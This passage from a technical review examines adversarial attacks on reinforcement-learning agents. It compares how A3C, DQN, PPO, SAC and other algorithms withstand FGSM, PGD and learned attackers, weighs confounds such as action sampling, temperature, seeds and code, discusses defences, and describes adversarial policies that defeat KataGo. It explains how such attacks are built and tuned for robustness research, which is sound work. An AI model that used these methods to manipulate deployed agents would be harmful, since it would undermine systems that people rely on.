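| A2C | 500,000 | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

Without a limit on interventions, the three agents were nearly equal. If their normal return was 500, the attacks ended each episode after about 9 to 12 steps, and the attacker controlled roughly three quarters of those steps. These conditions give an agent little chance to show any skill at recovery. A limit of ten interventions made little difference, because the attackers needed fewer than that.

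The gap appeared at a limit of five, when the DQN agent's score fell from 500 to about 38 and the A2C agent's fell to about 276. Behzadan and Hsu concluded that A2C was the most robust of the three and DQN the least.

However, the attacker could exceed the limit. In the published algorithm, it lost five points instead of one for each intervention beyond the fifth. Three extra interventions against the A2C agent would have meant a penalty of 15 points but could have raised the regret by about 260, so the attacker had a strong reason to make them. Behzadan and Hsu took the figures for five interventions from the attackers' training curves, at points where the attackers seemed to have settled on about five. A better attacker might have done more damage with five interventions.

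Another weakness is that the results appear to come from one agent per algorithm. Behzadan and Hsu tested the finished attackers over 100 episodes to see when they intervened, but they don't say how many victims they trained. The DQN agent also had a fifth of the A2C agent's training and a tenth of the PPO2 agent's. The experiment didn't include A3C, and it shows only that these agents differed in how well they coped with wrong actions, not that DQN caused the difference.

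### Greedy and sampling agents

A DQN agent acts greedily, but an A3C agent can sample its actions, and this difference alone can change how robust the two appear.

Suppose an attack cuts the probability of the best action from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises another action to 0.5. A greedy agent now takes the wrong action every time. A sampling agent still takes the best action 40% of the time, down from 90%, so the attack changes only half of its choices. In Pong, the greedy agent would keep moving its paddle the wrong way, while the sampling agent would move back and forth and might stay close enough to hit the ball.

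Sampling can also make an agent look less robust, because a weak attack may shift the action probabilities without changing which action is most likely. Whether sampling or always taking the most likely action looks more robust therefore depends on the strength of the attack.

Huang and colleagues state that their DQN agents acted deterministically and describe the A3C and TRPO policies as stochastic. If the A3C and TRPO agents sampled their actions during the tests, some of their advantage over DQN may have come from sampling. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, agents in practice usually sample during training and act deterministically afterwards, so readers can't assume either method when a paper doesn't specify one.

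Sampling is probably not the whole explanation, though. The A3C agents of Oikarinen and colleagues acted greedily and still won every point in Pong when the attacker could change each pixel by three brightness steps.

### How the softmax temperature changes the attack

The conversion of DQN's action values into probabilities also affects FGSM. To see how, start with an agent that has an action score $z_b$ for each action $b$ and prefers action $a^*$. The loss that FGSM tries to raise is

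$$J = -\log \frac{e^{z_{a^*}}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} = \log \sum_b e^{z_b} - z_{a^*}.$$

The gradient of the logarithm is the sum of the terms $e^{z_b} \nabla_x z_b$ divided by the sum of the terms $e^{z_b}$. Each factor $e^{z_b} / \sum_c e^{z_c}$ is the probability $\pi(b \mid x)$, so

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_b \pi(b \mid x)\, \nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}.$$

This is the probability-weighted sum of all the score gradients minus the gradient for the preferred action. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can also write it as a sum over the other actions:

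$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{b \ne a^*} \pi(b \mid x)\, \big(\nabla_x z_b - \nabla_x z_{a^*}\big).$$

Each term is a direction that raises one rival action relative to the preferred one, and the attack weights these directions by how likely each rival is. For DQN, the attacker replaces $z_b$ with $Q(x,b)/T$, where $T$ is the temperature. With two actions there is a single term, so $T$ changes only the gradient's length, which doesn't affect FGSM. With three or more actions, $T$ also changes the relative weights of the directions.

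For example, a DQN agent might assign values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 to three actions. Brightening a certain pixel narrows the gap between the first and second actions at a rate of 1, but widens the gap between the first and third at a rate of 2.

| Temperature | Weight of second action | Weight of third action | Combined effect of brightening | FGSM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | Darken the pixel |
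| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.95 | Brighten the pixel |

The weights in the table exclude the preferred action and sum to 1. The agent behaves identically in both rows, but the attack changes the pixel in opposite directions. At the lower temperature, the attack concentrates on the second-ranked action, which is usually the easiest way to change a greedy agent's action.

Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for every DQN agent. Another temperature might have produced a stronger attack, so DQN is at least as vulnerable as they reported and could be more so. An attacker could also divide A3C's scores by a temperature when computing the gradient, without changing how a greedy A3C agent behaves. A fair comparison would search for the most harmful temperature for each algorithm.

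The problem hardly affects Lin and colleagues' perturbations, which targeted the least preferred action, because that action is the same at any temperature. Temperature could still affect which frames their timing rule selected.

### One-step attacks and small samples

Rankings based on a single FGSM step may not hold under other attacks. *RoAd-RL* gives an example from LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a small spacecraft. The researchers plotted each agent's return against perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05 and divided the area under the curve by the area for the same agent without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss. SAC scored higher than DQN under FGSM (0.967 versus 0.793) but lower under PGD (0.590 versus 0.848).

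The comparison is imperfect because SAC had continuous actions and an $\ell_2$ limit, while DQN had discrete actions and an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Still, a researcher who used only FGSM would have called SAC more robust. PGD also did slightly less damage than FGSM to the DQN agent. Both attacks try to change the agent's action, and a more thorough search for a different action doesn't always find one that lowers the score more.

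A3C's advantage over DQN doesn't depend entirely on one-step attacks. Lin's team used a multi-step method, and the A2C agents in the first table did better than DQN against PA-AD in four of five games. To check that an attack is thorough enough, a researcher can add steps until the return stops falling. Zhang and colleagues did this for their most robust DQN agents, and 50 steps of PGD did no more damage than ten.

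Small samples are a more serious problem for the 2017 ranking. Huang's team tested at most three agents per algorithm in each game, and only one A3C agent in Seaquest. If the two algorithms were equally robust and differences between agents were random, one A3C agent would beat each of three DQN agents a quarter of the time. With three agents on each side, every A3C agent would beat every DQN agent one time in 20. Averaging over ten episodes per agent doesn't help with this, since it only measures the same agents more precisely.

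The agents also had different amounts of training. The A3C and TRPO agents each trained for 200 million steps, whereas the paper reports only that DQN trained for two days. More varied experience might make a policy less sensitive to unusual frames, whichever algorithm produced it.

### Are stronger agents more robust?

Lin and colleagues suggested that A3C may have been more robust because it was the stronger algorithm, and pointed to a similar finding for image classifiers. Their Pong result fits this idea, since DQN had the higher Pong score in 2016. But two algorithms are too few to support a general rule. A3C and DQN also differ in their loss functions, their use of stored experience and the way they explore, and any of these differences would explain the results equally well.

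Later studies point in the opposite direction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues trained A3C and PPO agents to lead troops in two battle scenarios built in the game StarCraft II. FGSM sharply lowered returns in most cases, but in one scenario the A3C agent seemed to resist even large perturbations. Without an attack, that agent played much worse than the PPO agent.

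To test whether A3C itself explained the resistance to FGSM, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped a PPO agent's training early, when its reward was about the same as the A3C agent's. This half-trained PPO agent resisted FGSM in much the same way. They then tested 10,000 random points around one observation and found that each weak agent gave nearly the same output at almost all of them, unlike the fully trained PPO agent. They concluded that how well an agent has trained may affect how well an attack works, and declined to rank A3C and PPO.

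An agent whose actions depend little on its observations is hard to mislead, but it usually plays badly. *RoAd-RL* reports a similar case. Its PPO agent in LunarLander reached a best average reward of only 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN, and its scores under attack rose to between 1.28 and 1.47 times the baseline. The researchers warn that this increase isn't genuine robustness, because small perturbations sometimes improved a poor policy by accident.

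*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) compared ready-made A2C and PPO agents on Atari games. Without an attack, the PPO agents scored higher in every game. When FGSM altered every frame, they generally did no better than the A2C agents, and in Qbert and Space Invaders they did much worse at the largest perturbations. When the attack was used only at random moments, the PPO agents tended to do better, but the difference was clear only in Pong. The researchers measured damage as total points lost, so the PPO agents had more to lose because they normally scored higher. This weakens the evidence against Lin's suggestion but doesn't support the suggestion either.

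*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports the same difficulty in tests of seven algorithms with random noise. A2C and other methods that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their normal scores than DQN and other value-based methods did. But the value-based methods scored higher overall, which the researchers call a confound.

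In Seaquest, agents that differ in skill can also play in completely different ways. The player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface regularly for oxygen. All three A2C agents that Such and colleagues trained dived to the bottom and shot fish until they ran out of oxygen, while the value-based agents had more sophisticated strategies. An attacker can't stop an agent from surfacing if the agent never surfaces anyway. If Huang's single A3C agent for Seaquest played like this, its robustness would be weak evidence about A3C in general.

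### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would train at least ten A3C agents and ten DQN agents per game, with the same network and input frames, and save each agent at several points during training. Researchers could then compare agents that earn about the same return without an attack. They would test every agent twice, once choosing actions greedily and once sampling them. For DQN, they would sample from a softmax of the action values, with the temperature set so that its choices were about as random as A3C's.

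With three skill levels and two action rules, this gives 12 combinations per game but requires only 20 training runs, because the same agents are reused across tests. Each agent should face random noise, PGD and a learned attack such as PA-AD at the same perturbation sizes. The researchers should also record how often each attack changes the agent's action and, separately, how much return the agent loses when forced to take a wrong action. If A3C lost its advantage once both agents acted greedily, the action rule would be the likely cause of that advantage. If the advantage disappeared at equal skill, the earlier results would mostly reflect how well the agents played.

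An experiment could also train another set of A3C agents without the entropy bonus, which DQN lacks. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar test of PPO on two simulated physical systems. The researchers trained ten agents at each of five strengths of the bonus, then added random noise to their observations. A stronger bonus made the agents more robust, but only up to an intermediate strength. The bonus may therefore contribute to A3C's resistance to attacks, although this test used random noise rather than an attack. It can't explain Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole result, because they set the bonus to zero.

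Other studies have already done parts of this experiment. Huang's team kept the network the same, and Dabholkar's team matched the skill of an A3C agent and a PPO agent. Qu's team assumed that all its agents, including those trained with DQN and A2C, chose actions greedily. Such's team gave all seven algorithms the same convolutional layers and saved many agents when they reached human-level scores, so that others could compare agents of similar skill. Those saved agents include A2C and Ape-X, a relative of DQN, but only the final versions of the DQN agents were available. Researchers could start with A2C and Ape-X, but a direct test of A3C against DQN would require training new agents.

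## Do findings on A3C hold for other algorithms?

The basic finding, that small perturbations can harm trained agents, also holds for DQN, PPO, TRPO, DDPG and several other algorithms. How much harm they do, and which algorithm or defence does best, depends on the attack, the task, the random seed and even the code. Results on A3C alone can't settle those questions for other algorithms.

### Four kinds of claim

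Researchers have used attacks on A3C to support four kinds of claim, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | FGSM can defeat an A3C agent in Pong | One agent |
| Why it exists | Small changes add up over many inputs | Experiments that vary the suspected cause |
| How large it is | FGSM leaves an agent with 12% of its return | Many agents, for each task and perturbation size |
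| What is best | A3C is more robust than DQN | Equally thorough tests of everything compared |

Finding a weakness in one agent shows that its algorithm can produce agents with that weakness, but not that all of the algorithm's agents have it or that other algorithms share it. For example, Kos and Song's A3C agent failed in Pong at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, while the A3C agents of Oikarinen and colleagues withstood an $\varepsilon$ more than ten times as large.

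Explaining a weakness is harder than demonstrating it. Suppose someone blames a weakness on A3C's stale gradients. Further attacks on A3C agents can't test this, because all A3C agents are trained with stale gradients. A researcher would also have to train agents with A2C, which avoids stale gradients, and keep everything else the same. Some explanations can be tested with A3C alone. For example, a researcher could test whether the number of inputs matters by training A3C agents on frames of different sizes.

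A simple calculation shows how little one algorithm can reveal about the rest. Suppose a researcher draws $n$ algorithms at random from all those in use and finds the same weakness in every one. If a share $q$ of all algorithms lacked the weakness, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With one algorithm, the bound is 95%, so nearly all the others could be free of the weakness. With three it is 63%, and with five it is 45%. The researcher would need 59 algorithms to bring it below 5%.

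Even these bounds are optimistic, because researchers choose popular algorithms rather than sampling at random, and popular algorithms are often related. A3C, A2C, TRPO and PPO are all policy-gradient methods, so testing all four may reveal little more than testing two.

The calculation also leaves out other kinds of evidence. Perturbations often transfer between agents trained with different algorithms, which suggests that the agents share a weakness. But a Q-learning robot got around the barriers that stopped A3C agents in mazes, so at least one finding on A3C may not apply more widely.

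### Why study only one algorithm?

One counterexample from A3C is enough to refute a general claim about agents, whether or not A3C is typical. For example, if a single A3C agent plays well but fails under a change too small to see, then it is false that every agent that plays well ignores such changes.

Using one algorithm also leaves fewer possible causes for a result. Oikarinen and colleagues compared A3C agents with and without RADIAL, so a difference between algorithms couldn't explain the outcome. If they had compared an undefended DQN agent with a defended A3C agent, the outcome could have been due to the algorithm, the defense or both.

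Computing time often determines how many algorithms a study can test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) estimates that five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. At that rate, training agents with five algorithms would take more than 5,000 days, not counting the time needed to attack them. A team with limited computing time has to choose between more algorithms, more tasks and more runs. To find out how much vulnerability varies between runs, 20 A3C agents are more useful than five agents from each of four algorithms.

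### Five algorithms, different rankings

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared PPO, TRPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG with two value networks) on the same five MuJoCo tasks. It measured the percentage change in reward under attack, using six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The study doesn't include A3C, but it shows how much a ranking of algorithms can depend on the attack.

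The black-box attacks used simple rules instead of gradients. One rule, for example, pushed every number in the observation or action towards the opposite sign, and another chose directions at random. For white-box attacks on observations, Liu's team used FGSM and PGD with 25 steps. A third white-box attack, MAS, used gradients to alter the agent's actions directly.

| Attack | Most robust | Most sensitive |
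|---|---|---|
| Black-box | SAC and TD3 | DDPG, or TRPO if the Ant task is left out |
| White-box, on observations | No clear winner | DDPG and TD3 |
| White-box, on actions | No clear winner | SAC, by a wide margin |

All five algorithms generally lost reward under attack, so the finding of a weakness held up well across algorithms. However, their ranking depended on the type of attack. SAC was among the best under black-box attacks but lost much of its reward under even a small MAS attack.

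Liu and colleagues call TD3 the most robust algorithm under both kinds of attack in their discussion, but in their conclusion they list it among the most sensitive to white-box attacks on observations. The discrepancy may arise because their overall white-box score averages results for FGSM, PGD and MAS. Small MAS attacks raised TD3's average reward by almost 100%, which could have offset its losses under the other two.

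That increase came from a single task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot moves in three dimensions. The black-box attack that pushed actions towards the opposite sign was among the most harmful attacks in the other four tasks, but in Ant it raised the reward of most algorithms. A study that used only Ant would have reached different conclusions about both the attacks and the algorithms.

The size of the perturbation mattered too. In black-box attacks with budgets of up to 50%, perturbing observations generally did at least as much harm as perturbing actions. Above 50%, the harm from perturbing observations levelled off, while the harm from perturbing actions kept increasing.

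Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC and TD3 resisted black-box attacks because both use two value networks, which reduces overestimation, and train with some randomness. SAC's randomness comes from an entropy bonus, which A3C also has. However, Liu and colleagues didn't train versions without these features, so their explanation is untested. SAC's weakness to MAS shows that an entropy bonus doesn't protect against every attack.

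### Defences change when the algorithm does

A defence developed for A3C may not work with another algorithm unless researchers redesign part of it. For example, the SA regularizer of Zhang and colleagues has three versions for different algorithms.

- A PPO agent in MuJoCo draws its actions from a normal distribution, so the penalty applies to changes in the mean of that distribution.
- A DDPG agent takes one fixed action in each state. Even a tiny change of action then counts as a completely different policy, and a penalty on that difference can't tell small changes from large ones. Zhang's team solved this by treating the agent as if it added random noise to its actions.
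- For DQN, the penalty protects the lead of the preferred action.

These versions don't protect their agents equally well. In Hopper, the DDPG agent kept 52% of its nominal return under the strongest attack and the PPO agent kept 40%. In Walker2d, the PPO agent kept more, at 50% compared with 36% for DDPG. Both comparisons use the same perturbation size and the same way of estimating the penalty.

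Some defences don't suit every kind of algorithm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that alternating training, the approach behind PA-ATLA, had previously been applied only to on-policy methods such as TRPO, PPO and A2C, which learn from the current policy's experience. A3C is also on-policy. SAC is off-policy, so it also learns from stored experience, and its policy changes constantly while the adversary is trying to learn from it. Nakanishi's team therefore designed a method for SAC that derives the adversary from the agent's own value estimates, so the adversary needs no separate training.

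A defence can be designed for several algorithms from the start. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against altered actions for both PPO and TD3. It adds a second value network, which estimates the return if an adversary alters every later action as harmfully as it can, but each algorithm needed its own training rule to use this estimate. In PPO, the estimate becomes part of the advantage. In TD3, the two value networks sometimes push the policy in opposite directions, so the defence removes the conflicting part of each gradient.

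Even for a single algorithm, the best defence can depend on the task. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compares the SA regularizer with alternating training, both applied to PPO. Under the strongest of six attacks, an agent with memory given alternating training scored 3,219 in Walker2d, compared with 2,908 for the SA regularizer, but only 716 in Ant, compared with 2,511. Combining the two defences gave the best result in all four tasks.

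### Attackers need tuning for each agent

A comparison is fair only if the attack suits every agent equally well. Andam and colleagues tested this while developing Advis, the training method whose A3C results are in their paper's appendix.

Advis estimates how an agent would do under attack from games it played without one. Like the strict upper bound that Oikarinen and colleagues tried, it assumes that an attack makes good actions as unlikely as possible and bad ones as likely as possible. It then weights each recorded game by

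$$\rho = \prod_k \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{old}(a_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $\pi_{old}$ is the policy that played the game and $\pi^{wc}$ is the worst case. This technique is known as importance sampling. Suppose an agent took three good actions with a probability of 0.6 each, and an attack could have lowered each probability to 0.4. The weight is $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 0.30, because the agent would have made those three choices only 30% as often under attack. Training then reduces the gap between the normal return and the estimated worst-case return.

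Multiplying so many ratios causes problems in long games. If each of 1,000 ratios is 0.9, the weight is about $10^{-46}$, and the game contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each game and raise $\varepsilon$ gradually during training.

To find out whether attack settings transfer, researchers trained PPO agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. For each defence, they selected the 5% of settings that did the most damage, or about 22. The selections for different defences had little in common. An attacker tuned on one agent can therefore fail against another, which makes that agent look more robust than it is.

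This is why they trained so many attackers. They used 2,328 against each agent: 1,296 based on PA-AD, 600 based on a method called SA-RL, and 432 based on Robust SARSA, which estimates the victim's action values and uses them to guide the attack. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The finding also casts doubt on comparisons between algorithms. If researchers tune an attack on A3C agents and reuse it on PPO agents, PPO has an unfair advantage.

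How researchers summarize the results can also change the ranking. In one comparison of five agents, an agent that some attackers defeated completely ranked first by both mean and median. Andam and colleagues prefer to average over the most damaging attackers, but the result then depends on how many they include. In Walker2d, Advis did better than the SA regularizer over the worst 2% of attackers but worse over larger shares.

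### The same defences with PPO and A3C

The appendix allows a direct comparison of three defences under PPO and A3C. The table shows each agent's lowest return against any Robust SARSA attacker, with standard deviations.

| Task | Algorithm | SA regularizer | RADIAL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 3,796 ± 92 | 4,028 ± 533 | 4,119 ± 62 |
| HalfCheetah | A3C | 3,638 ± 61 | 4,045 ± 1,099 | 4,164 ± 529 |
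| Hopper | PPO | 1,363 ± 265 | 859 ± 52 | 1,613 ± 307 |
| Hopper | A3C | 992 ± 105 | 955 ± 177 | 996 ± 125 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 803 ± 1,691 | 543 ± 658 | 3,190 ± 1,223 |
| Walker2d | A3C | 714 ± 743 | 1,726 ± 799 | 2,170 ± 829 |

Advis comes first in every row. The only change in the order is in Walker2d, where RADIAL and the SA regularizer swap places.

The agreement is weaker than it looks because many of the differences are small compared with the spread. In Hopper, only 41 points separate the three A3C agents, while each standard deviation is over 100. Averaging over the worst 5% of attackers instead of taking the single worst puts RADIAL ahead of the SA regularizer there, by 1,016 to 999. The comparison also covers only one of the three learned attacks, and PPO and A3C are closely related, so it provides little evidence about whether the ranking would hold for DQN or SAC.

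The size of the effect carried over less well than the order. With RADIAL, the A3C agent's return in Walker2d was more than three times the PPO agent's.

Another possible explanation for the A3C scores in Hopper is that the agents merely stood still. A Hopper agent earns about one point per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so an agent that stood still would score about 1,000, close to what all three A3C agents scored. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, saw DDPG agents settle for this strategy. The table of A3C results doesn't include returns without an attack, so it can't rule this out.

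### The same algorithm with different random seeds

Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings can differ considerably, because training starts from random weights and involves random choices. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much ($p = 0.0016$) that a reader could have mistaken them for the results of two different algorithms.

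They also criticized reporting only the best of several runs, and cited the 2016 A3C paper as an example. Huang and colleagues used only high-scoring agents, which likewise hides some of the variation between A3C agents.

Five runs may be far too few. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, in a benchmark that limits the agent to two or three hours of play. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much the results varied. Reliable median scores on this benchmark required 50 to 100 runs, but researchers usually report three to ten. Agarwal's team recommended a remedy that needs less computation, which is to report confidence intervals and average only the middle half of the scores.

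Those experiments measured performance without an attack. Robustness can be harder to measure, especially in the worst case. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* gives results for one defended PPO agent trained with three seeds. Its average success rate under attack varied by half a percentage point across the seeds (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but its success rate under the most harmful attack varied by almost 12 points (72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%).

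Some teams deal with this by training many more agents. Zhang and colleagues trained and attacked at least 15 agents for each version of PPO they compared this way. For DDPG, they reported the median of 11 runs. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* takes each result from the agent with median robustness among 21. No A3C attack study discussed so far used nearly as many agents per setting.

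The adversary's random seed also matters. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), agents trained against a single adversary did badly against adversaries from other training runs, while agents trained against three adversaries coped well. The A3C pendulum agent of Gu and colleagues also trained against only one adversary, so it may have learned to resist that adversary's particular pushes rather than pushes in general.

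### The same algorithm in different programs

Different implementations of the same algorithm can produce very different agents. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and the same main settings. After two million steps, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

Differences in implementation can be mistaken for differences between algorithms. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a study by Engstrom and colleagues that traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code. Such details could also explain differences in robustness.

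More mature software hasn't solved the problem. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. The three better implementations also differed significantly from one another in nine games.

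Hundal and colleagues examined the programs and found that differences in the code were the main cause. They had already seen examples in DQN. One library starts reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while another waits until much later. When frames are missing, one of the two repeats an existing frame and the other fills the gap with zeros. Choices like these affect what an agent learns and the input available to an attacker.

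They also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG. Two of the three outcomes they checked were reversed.

The code for a defence can also differ from the paper that describes it. Andam and colleagues found that the original RADIAL code for PPO uses a different loss from the one in the paper. The code for another defence, WocaR-RL, leaves out a part that its paper describes. Researchers who reuse the code and researchers who follow the paper may therefore test different defences under the same name.

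Differences between implementations are a particular problem for A3C, because the early attack papers used different ones and didn't always identify them. A convincing comparison of A3C with another algorithm would use at least two implementations of each. If the ranking changed with the implementation, the choice of algorithm would not explain it well.

### Opponents who never touch the image

All the image attacks on A3C assume that the attacker can change what the agent sees. In a two-player game, the attacker may not need to, because an opponent can make legal moves that lead to situations the agent handles badly.

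The best-known examples come from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo used 10 million steps of search per move.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman Go programs. By trying the attack on programs other than KataGo, the researchers showed that the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

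KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped only partly. An existing opponent, adapted to the December 2023 version, won 65% of games against it when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. The developer then added positions from that opponent too, but another adapted opponent still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. This win rate was lower than against the original, undefended program, which suggests that training had made the attack harder without removing the weakness.

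KataGo differs from an A3C agent in many ways, including its use of search, so these results don't show that A3C agents would fail in the same way. They do show why resistance to altered images isn't enough. RADIAL's bounds cover only small changes to each pixel, and an opponent's move can change the picture far more. If the ball in Pong is in a different place, some pixels may change by nearly the full range from 0 to 1, which is about 50 times the largest change in the RADIAL tests.

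The image attacks on A3C in Pong couldn't have revealed a weakness of this kind, because the game's built-in opponent always controlled the other paddle. To look for one, researchers would have to let the attacker control that paddle and train the attacker against a fixed A3C agent. The attacker would need neither the agent's weights nor access to its input.
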